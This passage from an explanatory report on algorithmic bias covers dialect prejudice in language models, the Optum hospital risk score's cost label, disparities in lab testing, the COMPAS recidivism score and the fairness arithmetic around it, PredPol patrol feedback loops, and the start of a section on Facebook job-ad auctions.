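| A direct question about African Americans | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Text in African American English | −1.1 | −1.0 |

The adjectives became much more positive when the question named the group, but hardly changed when only the dialect indicated it. Hofmann and colleagues think this happened because raters recognise open racism and mark it down, while the usual feedback data contained no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Larger models understood the dialect better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against its speakers. The web text used to train the models includes parodies of the dialect and little authentic use of it. Haq and Saldías cite an estimate that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, partly because automatic filters for quality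 and toxicity remove it more often than other text.

To check whether the models were biased against non-standard English in general, Hofmann and colleagues tested them on Appalachian English and on text containing random errors. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against mistakes could explain the results.

The pattern persists in newer models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote 35 short texts in both dialects and had 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answer yes-or-no questions about them. Every model called the African American English versions professional less often, by 77 percentage points on average. The gap was 69 points for whether the writer seemed educated and 31 points for whether the writer was hireable. Some of the gap in professional tone may reflect informality,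 since the texts used forms such as "ain't" and Törnberg did not compare them with casual standard English. Informality is a weaker explanation for the hireability gap. In another experiment, he changed only the name in a biography, and all 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by 3 points on average. He suspects that developers overcorrected for the bias that auditors most often look for.

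Models may show more prejudice when they rank people than when they judge them one at a time. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The differences between dialects were mostly small to moderate when a model rated one tweet at a time, and larger when it rated both versions together. In DeepSeek-V3, they grew by about half. Naming the dialect often increased the bias further, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that models show little prejudice when race is mentioned explicitly. But Hofmann and colleagues had named a racial group, not a dialect, and people can look down on a dialect without seeing that as racism. Training one model to give both versions equal scores reduced the gap for some traits and widened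 it for others.

In all these experiments, a model judges someone from very little information. Style may matter much less when the model has facts to judge by. Priest (2026) found this in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, which used real complaints to US financial companies. Two language models, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles that varied by the writer's apparent age, education, class and type of area. Three AI systems then decided whether the customer should get money. Older, better educated and higher-class styles did slightly better, but in a test on 1,000 new complaints no gap was larger than 0.5 percentage points. Changing the facts had at least 49 times as much effect as changing the style. Priest did not test African American English, so his results don't show that its speakers would fare as well.

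Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, mostly by chance rather than because of the writer's apparent background. Rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision removed 94% of GPT-4o-mini's education gap and 87% of its class gap. However, it did not make individual decisions more consistent, and in another system it reversed two gaps.

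### From use back to data

Gaps like these could sustain themselves. If a chatbot is better and cheaper in English, more people may use it in English, and developers may then train the next model on their conversations and ratings. This feedback loop would resemble the college's, except that records would be missing because people gave up on the tool, not because it had rejected them.

Researchers have good evidence for only some of the steps. Serval's experiment shows that more text in a language makes its tokens cheaper, and the translation scores are consistent with more text also improving answers. There is some evidence that human feedback passes raters' preferences on to models. Haq and Saldías cite a study of reward models, which learn from human ratings and then stand in for the raters during training. The reward models were about 4% less accurate on African American English and often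 preferred standard English.

The steps in between are conjecture. Poor answers may drive people away, but Zhou and colleagues describe non-native English speakers as a fast-growing group of chatbot users. Vendors seldom publish how much of their feedback comes from each country or language, or how much it improves their models. Even an exact count of users by country would be a poor guide to how much feedback is in each language, because people don't always write in their country's languages. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers, but the Philippine internet is mostly in English, so heavy use of chatbots in the Philippines might mainly produce more English text.

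Languages with little training data have been catching up in translation and on Anthropic's exam questions, which suggests that the loop is not the main influence there. Presumably this is because developers can seek out or pay for data that users do not supply. The tokeniser is harder to change, since a model with a new vocabulary has to relearn how to read its input. Câmara, who founded a Brazilian AI company, points out that most "national" language models are adapted from a foreign model and normally keep its tokeniser. A vocabulary that Brazilian developers built for Portuguese needed about 24% fewer tokens for Guarani and Quechua, two Indigenous languages of South America, than the best of six global tokenisers, but it had no way to represent much of the text in non-Latin scripts.

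## A US hospital risk score that predicted cost

US hospitals used software to choose patients for extra care, and it passed over Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it chose. The software was trained to predict the cost of each patient's care, which is a poor measure of illness. Chatbots serve Yoruba speakers less well partly because developers have little text in Yoruba, but the hospital software had detailed records for both Black and white patients, and its cost data were accurate.

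The extra care comes from high-risk care management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses help from dedicated nurses and more appointments with a primary care doctor. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers buy scores that rank patients by expected need. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used. They had its inputs, label and scores, along with data on the patients' later health. Outsiders rarely get this access to a commercial product. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified the product as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group.

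### What the score used and why it predicted cost

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software predicted the total cost of each patient's care in the coming year. It used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

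Cost had practical advantages as a label. Insurers record it for every patient in the same unit, whereas measuring illness requires someone to decide how diabetes compares with depression. Cost also mattered directly to the hospitals, many of which had contracts with insurers that made them share the financial risk of their patients' care. Sick people also cost more on average. Predicting cost was standard in the industry, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used scores, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

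### Equal scores, unequal illness

At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Blood tests and other measurements also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes, and more severe kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

This happened because bills measure the care people receive, which can be less than the care they need. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each chronic condition costs $3,000 a year to treat when a patient gets all the recommended care. A patient with four conditions then costs $12,000. Another patient has five conditions but misses a fifth of the recommended care because of long working hours or distrust of doctors. That patient costs $2,400 per condition, which also comes to $12,000. A model that predicts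 both bills perfectly will give the two patients the same score, even though the second has more conditions. It can do this without knowing anyone's race, since last year's claims show who uses less care.

At the hospital, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, or $1,144 less when Obermeyer and colleagues held the specific conditions constant. Spending on Black patients went less to inpatient surgery and specialists and more to emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the difference. The team suggests that poverty makes it harder to reach a doctor or take time off work, and that some Black patients trust doctors less or get worse treatment from them. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more recommended preventive care than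 those assigned to a white doctor.

### Calibrated for cost but not for health

A score is calibrated across two groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. For a score R and an outcome Y, this means

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white],

where E stands for the average. The answer depends on which outcome goes in as Y.

| Outcome | Patients compared | Black patients | White patients |
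|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year | At the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year | In the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions | At the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

At the same score, the two groups' costs differed by only 3% to 4%, so an auditor who checked the predictions against later bills would have found almost nothing wrong. An auditor who compared selection rates might have concluded that the score favoured Black patients. By the study's figures, about 4.5% of Black patients scored above the 97th percentile, compared with 2.8% of white patients. But Black patients were also much sicker, with 58% more active chronic conditions on average, while their bills were only 12% higher.

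Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the risk scores with a different outcome, the patients' health, using their health records. Checking the hospital's bills more carefully would not have helped, because they had no errors like the missing certificates that misled the college's auditor in the earlier example.

### What a different label changes

The study's best-known result is that correcting the bias would raise Black patients' share of those automatically identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. The team estimated this with a simulation that replaced white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used information about illnesses that no model would have in advance, and it never moved sicker white patients up from below the threshold. A hospital that changed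 its label would therefore probably see a smaller increase.

The team got a more realistic estimate by training three new models on the same inputs, again without race, but with different labels. One label, "avoidable cost", is the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
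|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled Black patients' share of the group. Because the programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, it matters less that the hospital would reach patients who account for less of its total spending. The model trained on avoidable cost identified more of both the avoidable spending and the illness than the one trained on total cost, so even a hospital concerned only with its budget would have had a reason to change the label.

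Optum repeated the researchers' analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then retrained the model to predict an index combining health and cost, with the same inputs and training method. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They hoped to build on this in a later version of the product.

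### The vendor's defence

Optum publicly defended the product. Morse quotes the company's statement in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, which said the researchers had confirmed that the model was "highly predictive of cost". Optum called their conclusions and the hospital's use of the model "misleading", because the score was meant to be one of many pieces of information, the most important being the doctor's knowledge of the patient. In October 2019, New York's regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it, the Star Tribune reported.

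Optum was right that the model did what it was built to do. That shifts some of the responsibility to the hospital, which used a forecast of spending to find people in need. But the study also found that doctors did very little to correct the score. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

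A competitor's results suggest that predicting cost doesn't always produce this bias. In *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias* (2020), Rode and Leida examined their own company's scores, which predict cost mainly from diagnoses and leave out past spending. They compared 135,247 Black patients in Medicare, the federal insurance for older and disabled people, with the same number of white patients of similar ages. In the top 3% of one model's scores, white patients averaged 21.7 chronic conditions and Black patients 21.5. Rode and Leida think leaving out past spending helped avoid the bias.

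Their data allow another explanation. Black patients in this sample had almost exactly as many recorded conditions as white patients, but their bills were about 7% higher. Predicting cost understates a group's need when its bills are low for how sick its members are, and by this count Black patients' bills were not low. Rode and Leida also acknowledge that they could count only diagnosed conditions.

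### Patients nobody tested

Undiagnosed illness is a problem for any label based on health. Developers of hospital models often take the label from laboratory tests and record untested patients as healthy. They do this because a model trained only on tested patients may not work for anyone else.

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, studied the effects of disparate censorship, their term for doctors testing one group less than another. The danger comes from undertesting, when doctors test one group's patients less often than patients in the other group with the same risk. More of the undertested group's sick patients can then be recorded as healthy. A model trained on those records may give that group low scores, and doctors who follow the scores will test its members even less. The missed illness never appears in the data to correct this feedback loop.

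Unequal testing does not always create a group gap in the model. If the two groups have the same risk and look the same in the model's data, the model underestimates everyone's risk equally, much as the flipped labels in the Folktables employment data affected both groups. In simulations, a gap opened when doctors undertested the group with more illness. When they undertested the group with less illness, the model's accuracy at ranking patients within each group differed by at most 0.01, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A gap also appeared when the signs of an illness differed between the groups and doctors did not account for this when deciding whom to test.

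Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, measured how unequal testing is, using records of emergency visits to teaching hospitals in Boston and in Ann Arbor, Michigan. In Boston, 69.6% of white patients and 60.5% of Black patients had a complete blood count. Much of this difference reflected age and the reason for the visit, so the team matched each Black patient's visit with one by a white patient of the same age and sex, with the same complaint and urgency rating from the nurse. This left 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Ann Arbor.

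| Test | White rate minus Black rate, Boston | White rate minus Black rate, Ann Arbor |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Metabolic panel | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Blood culture, for infection | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Troponin, for heart damage | −2.1 points | −2.2 points |

The differences are small but similar in both cities. They don't all go in the same direction, since Black patients had more troponin tests. In Boston, doctors ordered blood cultures for 10.3% of white patients and 9.5% of matched Black patients. If the missing cultures would have found infections as often as the ones doctors ordered, the records would understate Black patients' infections by about 8% compared with white patients'. The true figure is probably lower, because doctors tend to skip tests for the people they think least likely to be ill. The study can't show whether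 doctors tested Black patients too little or white patients too much.

A model can treat untested patients as unknown instead of healthy. In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) developed a training method that estimates the missing test results. It reduced the gap between groups without lowering the model's overall accuracy, both on artificial data and in a task based on real records of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

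### Labels in use in 2025 and 2026

Some newer scores predict health events directly. In Maryland, scores covering about 2.1 million people in public insurance programmes estimate each patient's risk of an avoidable hospital visit or a severe complication of diabetes (Goetschius, Barefoot and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Score Specifications and Codebook for The Hilltop Institute's Pre- Models*). Doctors' practices and insurers use the scores to decide who gets extra care.

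*Predicting Severe Diabetes Complications Using Administrative Claims Data in Maryland* (2026) compares the diabetes score with the HCC score, which the federal government designed to adjust payments to insurers for their members' expected costs. Over one month, the tenth of patients with the highest diabetes scores had 56.9% of the severe complications, compared with 37.5% for the top tenth by HCC score. The diabetes score's advantage may come partly from newer data, because the HCC scores relied on claims at least a year old. The new label still depends on access to care, since it counts a complication only if the patient reaches a hospital. The evaluation did not compare how ill patients of different races were at the same score.

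Developers still often train models to predict cost or use cost to judge how well a model works. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) described an AI tool for sorting patients by risk. The evidence for the tool included the fact that its high-risk group had a higher average cost ($31,078 a year) than the group chosen by HCC scores ($22,219).

A score that predicts cost more accurately can be a worse measure of need. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* presents Franklin, a model that predicts spending much better than the HCC score does. Franklin puts 15.8% of Black patients and 22.9% of Hispanic patients in the lowest tenth of predicted cost, up from 10.1% and 12.2% under HCC, and these shares closely match actual spending. This accuracy is useful for paying insurers, but if spending on these patients is low because they have trouble getting care, a hospital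 that used Franklin to choose people for extra help would miss more of those who need it.

### US rules on patient-care algorithms

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A rule in the Federal Register (2024) applies this to "patient care decision support tools". Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* explains that the term includes risk assessment tools. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or another protected attribute, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. They had to comply by May 1, 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations* (2024).

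A search for such inputs could easily miss the fault in Optum's score. A hospital would have had to examine the score because it used age and sex, but race was not an input, and the racial gap came from the label, which was cost. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply.

In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the rule that concerned gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest remains in force. In July 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ended liability for disparate impact in its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, an older law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. HHS now treats statistical gaps only as possible evidence of intentional discrimination. The change took effect immediately, without a public comment period, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates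 Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. The rule on patient-care tools still stands, but the change makes federal action less likely against a score like Optum's, whose unequal effect nobody seems to have intended.

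## Crime prediction trained on arrest records

Courts and police forces use software to predict crime, and much of it learns from police records. These records have the same weakness as the hospital's cost data. A judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the records show only whether police arrested that person again. A group's arrest rate is roughly

share who offend × chance that police catch an offender,

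plus any arrests of innocent people. One group can have a higher rate than another because more of its members offend, because police watch it more closely, or for both reasons. Arrest figures alone can't show which.

Many offenders are never caught. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures showing that US police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. For drug offences, surveys provide an estimate of offending that doesn't depend on arrests. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites figures showing that Black people are about 12.5% of illegal drug users in the United States but 29% of those arrested for drug offences. This is nearly three times as many arrests per user as for everyone else. Some of the difference could reflect dealing, which the survey figures leave out.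 For most other crimes, nobody has a reliable count of offenders, so the size of any distortion in arrest records is unknown.

### A score for defendants

Northpointe's COMPAS software estimates the risk that a defendant will commit a new offence within two years. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered a questionnaire when they arrived at the jail, and the software gave them a score from 1 to 10. Northpointe calls 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

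The news organisation ProPublica obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and matched them with later criminal records. Its analysis, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, treats a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The table is based on the counts in that analysis.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
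| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a medium or high score. If such a score added 30 days in jail, Black defendants in this group would spend about six more days in jail on average than white defendants.

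Northpointe replied that the score was fair because it meant the same thing for both groups. Among the defendants it flagged, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. Other researchers confirmed that COMPAS was calibrated, in the sense used for the hospital score. ProPublica answered that this may satisfy judges but looks very different to a defendant whom the software has wrongly classed as a future criminal.

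Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found that ProPublica had mistakenly applied a two-year cut-off only to people without a new arrest. This left too many rearrested people in the data and raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake changed precision but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because the false positive rate is calculated only from people who were not rearrested and the false negative rate only from people who were.

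### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' measures are tied together by arithmetic. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number correctly flagged is pN × (1 − false negative rate). For every correct flag there are (1 − precision) ÷ precision wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people with no new arrest gives

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate).

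If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In this invented example, both groups have a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 40%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| New arrest | 500 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 160 |
| No new arrest | 500 | 600 |
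| False positive rate | 40% | 27% |

The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or no flag is ever wrong. To bring Black defendants' false positive rate down to white defendants' while keeping precision equal, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to have a new arrest, instead of 28%. Another option is to equalise both error rates and let precision differ, for example by setting a separate threshold for each race. Chouldechova thinks allowing unequal precision may be the best choice in some cases, but separate thresholds would treat two people with the same score differently because of their race.

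### What the theorem leaves open

The identity explains only part of the gap that ProPublica found. If COMPAS had had the same precision and false negative rate for Black defendants as for white ones, its false positive rate for Black defendants would have been 38%, not 45%. Criminal history does not fully explain the gap either. Among defendants with no new arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of a medium or high score were 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, after adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

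The identity also does not determine which measure should be equal. A false positive does serious harm when a high score keeps someone in jail. But some scores are meant to bring people extra support, and then the people harmed most may be those who wrongly get low scores.

The identity also takes the recorded base rates as given. Suppose that 60% of both groups in the example actually reoffend, but police catch five in six of group A's reoffenders and only four in six of group B's. The recorded base rates will be 50% and 40%, as in the table, and the score will pass Northpointe's test, since 60% of the people it flags in each group have a new arrest. But if the chance of being caught doesn't depend on the score, 72% of those flagged in group A actually reoffend, compared with 90% in group B. The score is then too harsh on the group that police watch more closely, and no audit based on arrests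 would reveal it. Chouldechova warned that unequal chances of being caught could make such fairness tests misleading.

### Does a model widen the disparity?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that prediction software worsens the bias in its data. They trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS data that ProPublica released, and reported that the model widened the racial disparity by 20.58%.

The measure is a ratio in which 1 means equal treatment. It was 0.4821 in the data and 0.3755 in the model's predictions, so its distance from 1 grew by 20.58%. This means Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be labelled high risk in the data and 2.66 times as likely in the predictions.

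The experiment used COMPAS's own score as the label, not whether anyone had a new arrest. It therefore shows that an imitation of COMPAS had a wider disparity than COMPAS, and does not support the conclusion that COMPAS exaggerates the disparity in arrests. The paper's appendix counts scores of 5 or more as high, while its main text uses 6 or more.

A threshold can also widen the disparity in this way when the estimates are accurate. The college's scores were right on average in both districts. South's rate of finishing the course was 0.8 times North's, but with the threshold at 50%, its rate of getting a place was 0.6 times North's. By the paper's formula, the disparity doubled. This happens because a threshold turns a 60% chance into a yes and a 40% chance into a no.

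ProPublica's counts allow a more useful comparison between COMPAS scores and actual arrests. Black and white defendants differed by 12 percentage points in how often they were arrested again, and by 24 points in how often they scored medium or high. By the paper's formula, that is an increase of about 74%, though the mistake Barenstein found makes the figure rough. This is bias amplification as defined earlier, and it matters to defendants if judges act on the score category alone. But it doesn't show that the underlying risk estimates were biased against Black people, because the threshold for a medium score may account for much of the increase.

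Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing each group's average estimated risk with its actual rate. In a standard logistic regression that includes race as an input, the two figures must match on the training data, so any widening of the gap between groups in that data comes from the threshold alone.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also argue that a fairer model doesn't have to make the public less safe. If arrests overstate one group's offending, a score that predicts arrests less well may predict crime better. That reasoning is sound, but the right size of correction depends on how biased arrests are, and they acknowledge that a fairness rule could correct too much or too little. One of their adjusted models made the groups equal by putting 98% of Black people and 99% of everyone else in the same risk category, so a judge could barely use it to tell defendants apart.

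### Patrols that follow their own records

PredPol predicted where crime would happen, not who would commit it. Police used its daily forecasts to choose which small areas to patrol. The software used only the type, place and time of past crimes, and its method came from models of earthquake aftershocks. The expected crime rate in an area at time t is

μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is the area's usual rate, the tᵢ are the times of earlier recorded crimes there, θ is the average number of further crimes that each one sets off, and ω is how quickly the effect fades. Every new record raises the forecast, even if an officer made it while patrolling there because of an earlier forecast.

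In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated where drug users lived by applying a national health survey to a simulated population that matched the city's. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but two mostly non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. They then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have directed patrols at Black residents about twice as often as at white residents, although estimated drug use was similar between the two groups.

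That disparity came from the existing records alone. Lum and Isaac then added feedback by assuming that police would record 20% more crimes wherever the software sent them. With this change, the forecasts concentrated more and more on the areas the software had already picked.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simpler model to prove how this can happen. An urn contains red balls for crimes recorded in one district and black balls for crimes recorded in another. Each day, a ball is drawn at random and put back, and the only officer goes to the district that matches its colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour is added. When visits find crime 11% of the time in one district and 10% in the other, the officer eventually spends almost every day in the first. When the rates are equal, how the officer's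 time is finally split depends on the starting records and luck.

The loop is easier to follow if each month's patrols depend only on the crimes that patrols found the month before. Suppose police make 100 patrols a month, and find an average of 0.6 crimes per patrol in district A and 0.4 per patrol in district B. Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols should be proportional to crime, which would give A 60 patrols.

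| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 36 | 16 |
| 3 | 69 | 31 | 42 | 12 |
| 4 | 77 | 23 | 46 | 9 |
| 5 | 84 | 16 | 50 | 7 |

The split is right in month 2, but patrolling A more turns up extra crimes there, which the police then treat as evidence that A has more crime. The total number of crimes they find rises from 50 to 57, so the software would seem to be improving.

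Ensign and colleagues correct the data by discarding some of the records. Police keep the record of each crime found in one district with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. In month 2, they would keep 40% of A's 36 records, or 14.4, and 60% of B's 16, or 9.6. A would then have 14.4 of the 24 kept records, or 60%, so its share of patrols would stay at the correct level. The correction changes only the data that goes into the software, so a police force could apply it without access to the vendor's code.

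Crimes that victims report weaken the loop, because they reach the records wherever the police are. If reports match the true crime rates and count for as much as patrol discoveries, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives district A 65% of patrols in the long run instead of all of them, which is still more than its 60% share of crime. Ensign and colleagues apply the correction only to crimes that patrols discover, because reports don't depend on where police are sent.

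In simulations with Oakland data, PredPol's forecasts varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right proportions. With the correction, they stayed around the right values but still fluctuated. The correction also assumes that an hour of patrol finds crime at the true rate in every district. If officers search people in district A for things they would ignore in district B, the records will still exaggerate crime in A.

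### The Los Angeles trial

The best field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The map came from either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random, and the officers didn't know which. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reported that the algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as analysts did, in this trial and another in Kent, England.

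*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compares arrests by ethnic group in the Los Angeles trial. The table shows Black people's share of all arrests of Black, Latino and white people.

| Division | Whole division, analyst's map | Whole division, algorithm's map | Inside boxes, analyst's map | Inside boxes, algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
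| Foothill | 11.5% | 10.8% | 2 of 33 | 9 of 61 |
| North Hollywood | 14.9% | 14.9% | 9 of 34 | 15 of 57 |
| Southwest | 66.4% | 67.3% | 71 of 102 | 158 of 208 |

There was no significant difference between the two kinds of map, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled with the algorithm's maps, but so did reported crime there, and total arrests in the divisions did not rise significantly.

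Even a large bias inside the algorithm's boxes would barely change the results for whole divisions, because only about 6% of arrests on the algorithm's days took place there. The results inside the boxes are more relevant but much less precise than the division-wide ones. In Southwest, Black people accounted for 70% of arrests inside the boxes with the analyst's maps and 76% with the algorithm's. Their true share with the algorithm could plausibly be anywhere from 4 percentage points lower than with the analyst to 17 points higher, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect.

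The trial also compared the algorithm with analysts rather than with ordinary patrols, so it would not show whether both kinds of map sent officers to the same sort of neighbourhood. Because the maps alternated from day to day, extra crimes that officers recorded on one day could have influenced both kinds of map later. The trial therefore could not have detected a feedback loop, though one was less likely here than in Oakland, because the algorithm forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which police mostly record when victims report them.

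Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest, and that their study can't show whether arrests were already biased. They say pessimism may be warranted if a system uses data on arrests, or on crimes that police have more discretion to pursue. The results of the trial and the Oakland simulation are compatible because the two tested the same method on different kinds of record.

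Later evidence makes the software look less useful. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* notes that several of the 2015 study's authors had a financial stake in PredPol, and that a randomised trial of a different system in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analysed PredPol forecasts and found that they fell more often on areas with more Black and Latino residents. That pattern alone doesn't show that the forecasts were wrong. The police in Elgin, Illinois, stopped using the software, and their deputy chief likened it to "bias-by-proxy".

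### What is in use or banned in 2026

Courts and parole boards across the United States still use scores like COMPAS, according to Cofone and Khern-am-nuai. Police use some newer systems to decide whom to stop. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a US Border Patrol programme that scans records from number-plate cameras and flags drivers whose journeys look suspicious, so that officers can pull them over.

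Almost three-quarters of UK police forces use technology to try to predict crime, according to Amnesty International UK's *19,403 people called on the UK to ban "crime predicting" technology*. At the start of 2026, the government created Police.AI to examine such tools and help bring them to the 43 forces in England and Wales. Liberty's *Predictive policing* argues that Police.AI needs a legal framework and real power to be effective.

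According to Fair Trials' *Partial ban on predictive policing included in final EU AI Act*, the Act bans some systems that use personality traits or characteristics to predict whether a particular person will commit a crime, but not systems that forecast where crime will happen. Statewatch's *New technology, old injustice* reported in 2025 that police across Europe are developing and using such forecasts. A police force in the EU may therefore still run a place-based system on its own patrol records, the kind of data most likely to create a feedback loop.

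## Job adverts placed by an auction

Facebook may show a job advert mostly to men even when the employer asks for it to be shown to both men and women. This can happen without faulty records like those behind crime prediction, because the platform's software is designed to get cheap views and likely clicks, and either aim can leave one group out. People who never see the advert are excluded before anyone screens the applications.

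### How the auction chooses who sees an advert

Whenever Facebook has space for an advert on someone's screen, it runs an auction among the advertisers whose chosen audience includes that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an advert's total value:

bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

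The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the viewer will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. The quality score is a rating of the advert's picture and text. The advert with the highest total value wins the space. Most advertisers set only a budget and a goal. Meta, which owns Facebook, then bids on their behalf and does not tell them what each viewer cost.

Price alone can skew who sees a job advert. In this invented example, shops bid more for women's attention to attract them as customers. An employer wants as many views as possible for its money. A view, which advertisers call an impression, is one showing of the advert to one person. The predicted click rate is the same for everyone, and the employer pays the highest rival bid for each view it wins.

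| Highest rival bid | Men's views on offer | Women's views on offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 400 | 100 |
| 2 cents | 300 | 200 |
| 3 cents | 200 | 300 |
| 4 cents | 100 | 400 |

The software buys the cheapest views first, so the result depends on the budget.

| Budget | Men's views | Women's views | Men's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| $15 | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| $30 | 900 | 600 | 60% |
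| $50 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

The platform's click predictions can skew who sees an advert even if rivals bid equally for men and women. Suppose 250 views by men and 250 by women are available at each of the four prices. The employer bids $1 per click, and the platform predicts that 3.5% of men and 1.5% of women will click. A man's view is worth 3.5 cents to the employer and a woman's 1.5 cents. With a large enough budget, the advert wins 750 views by men and 250 by women.

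### A science-careers advert in 191 countries

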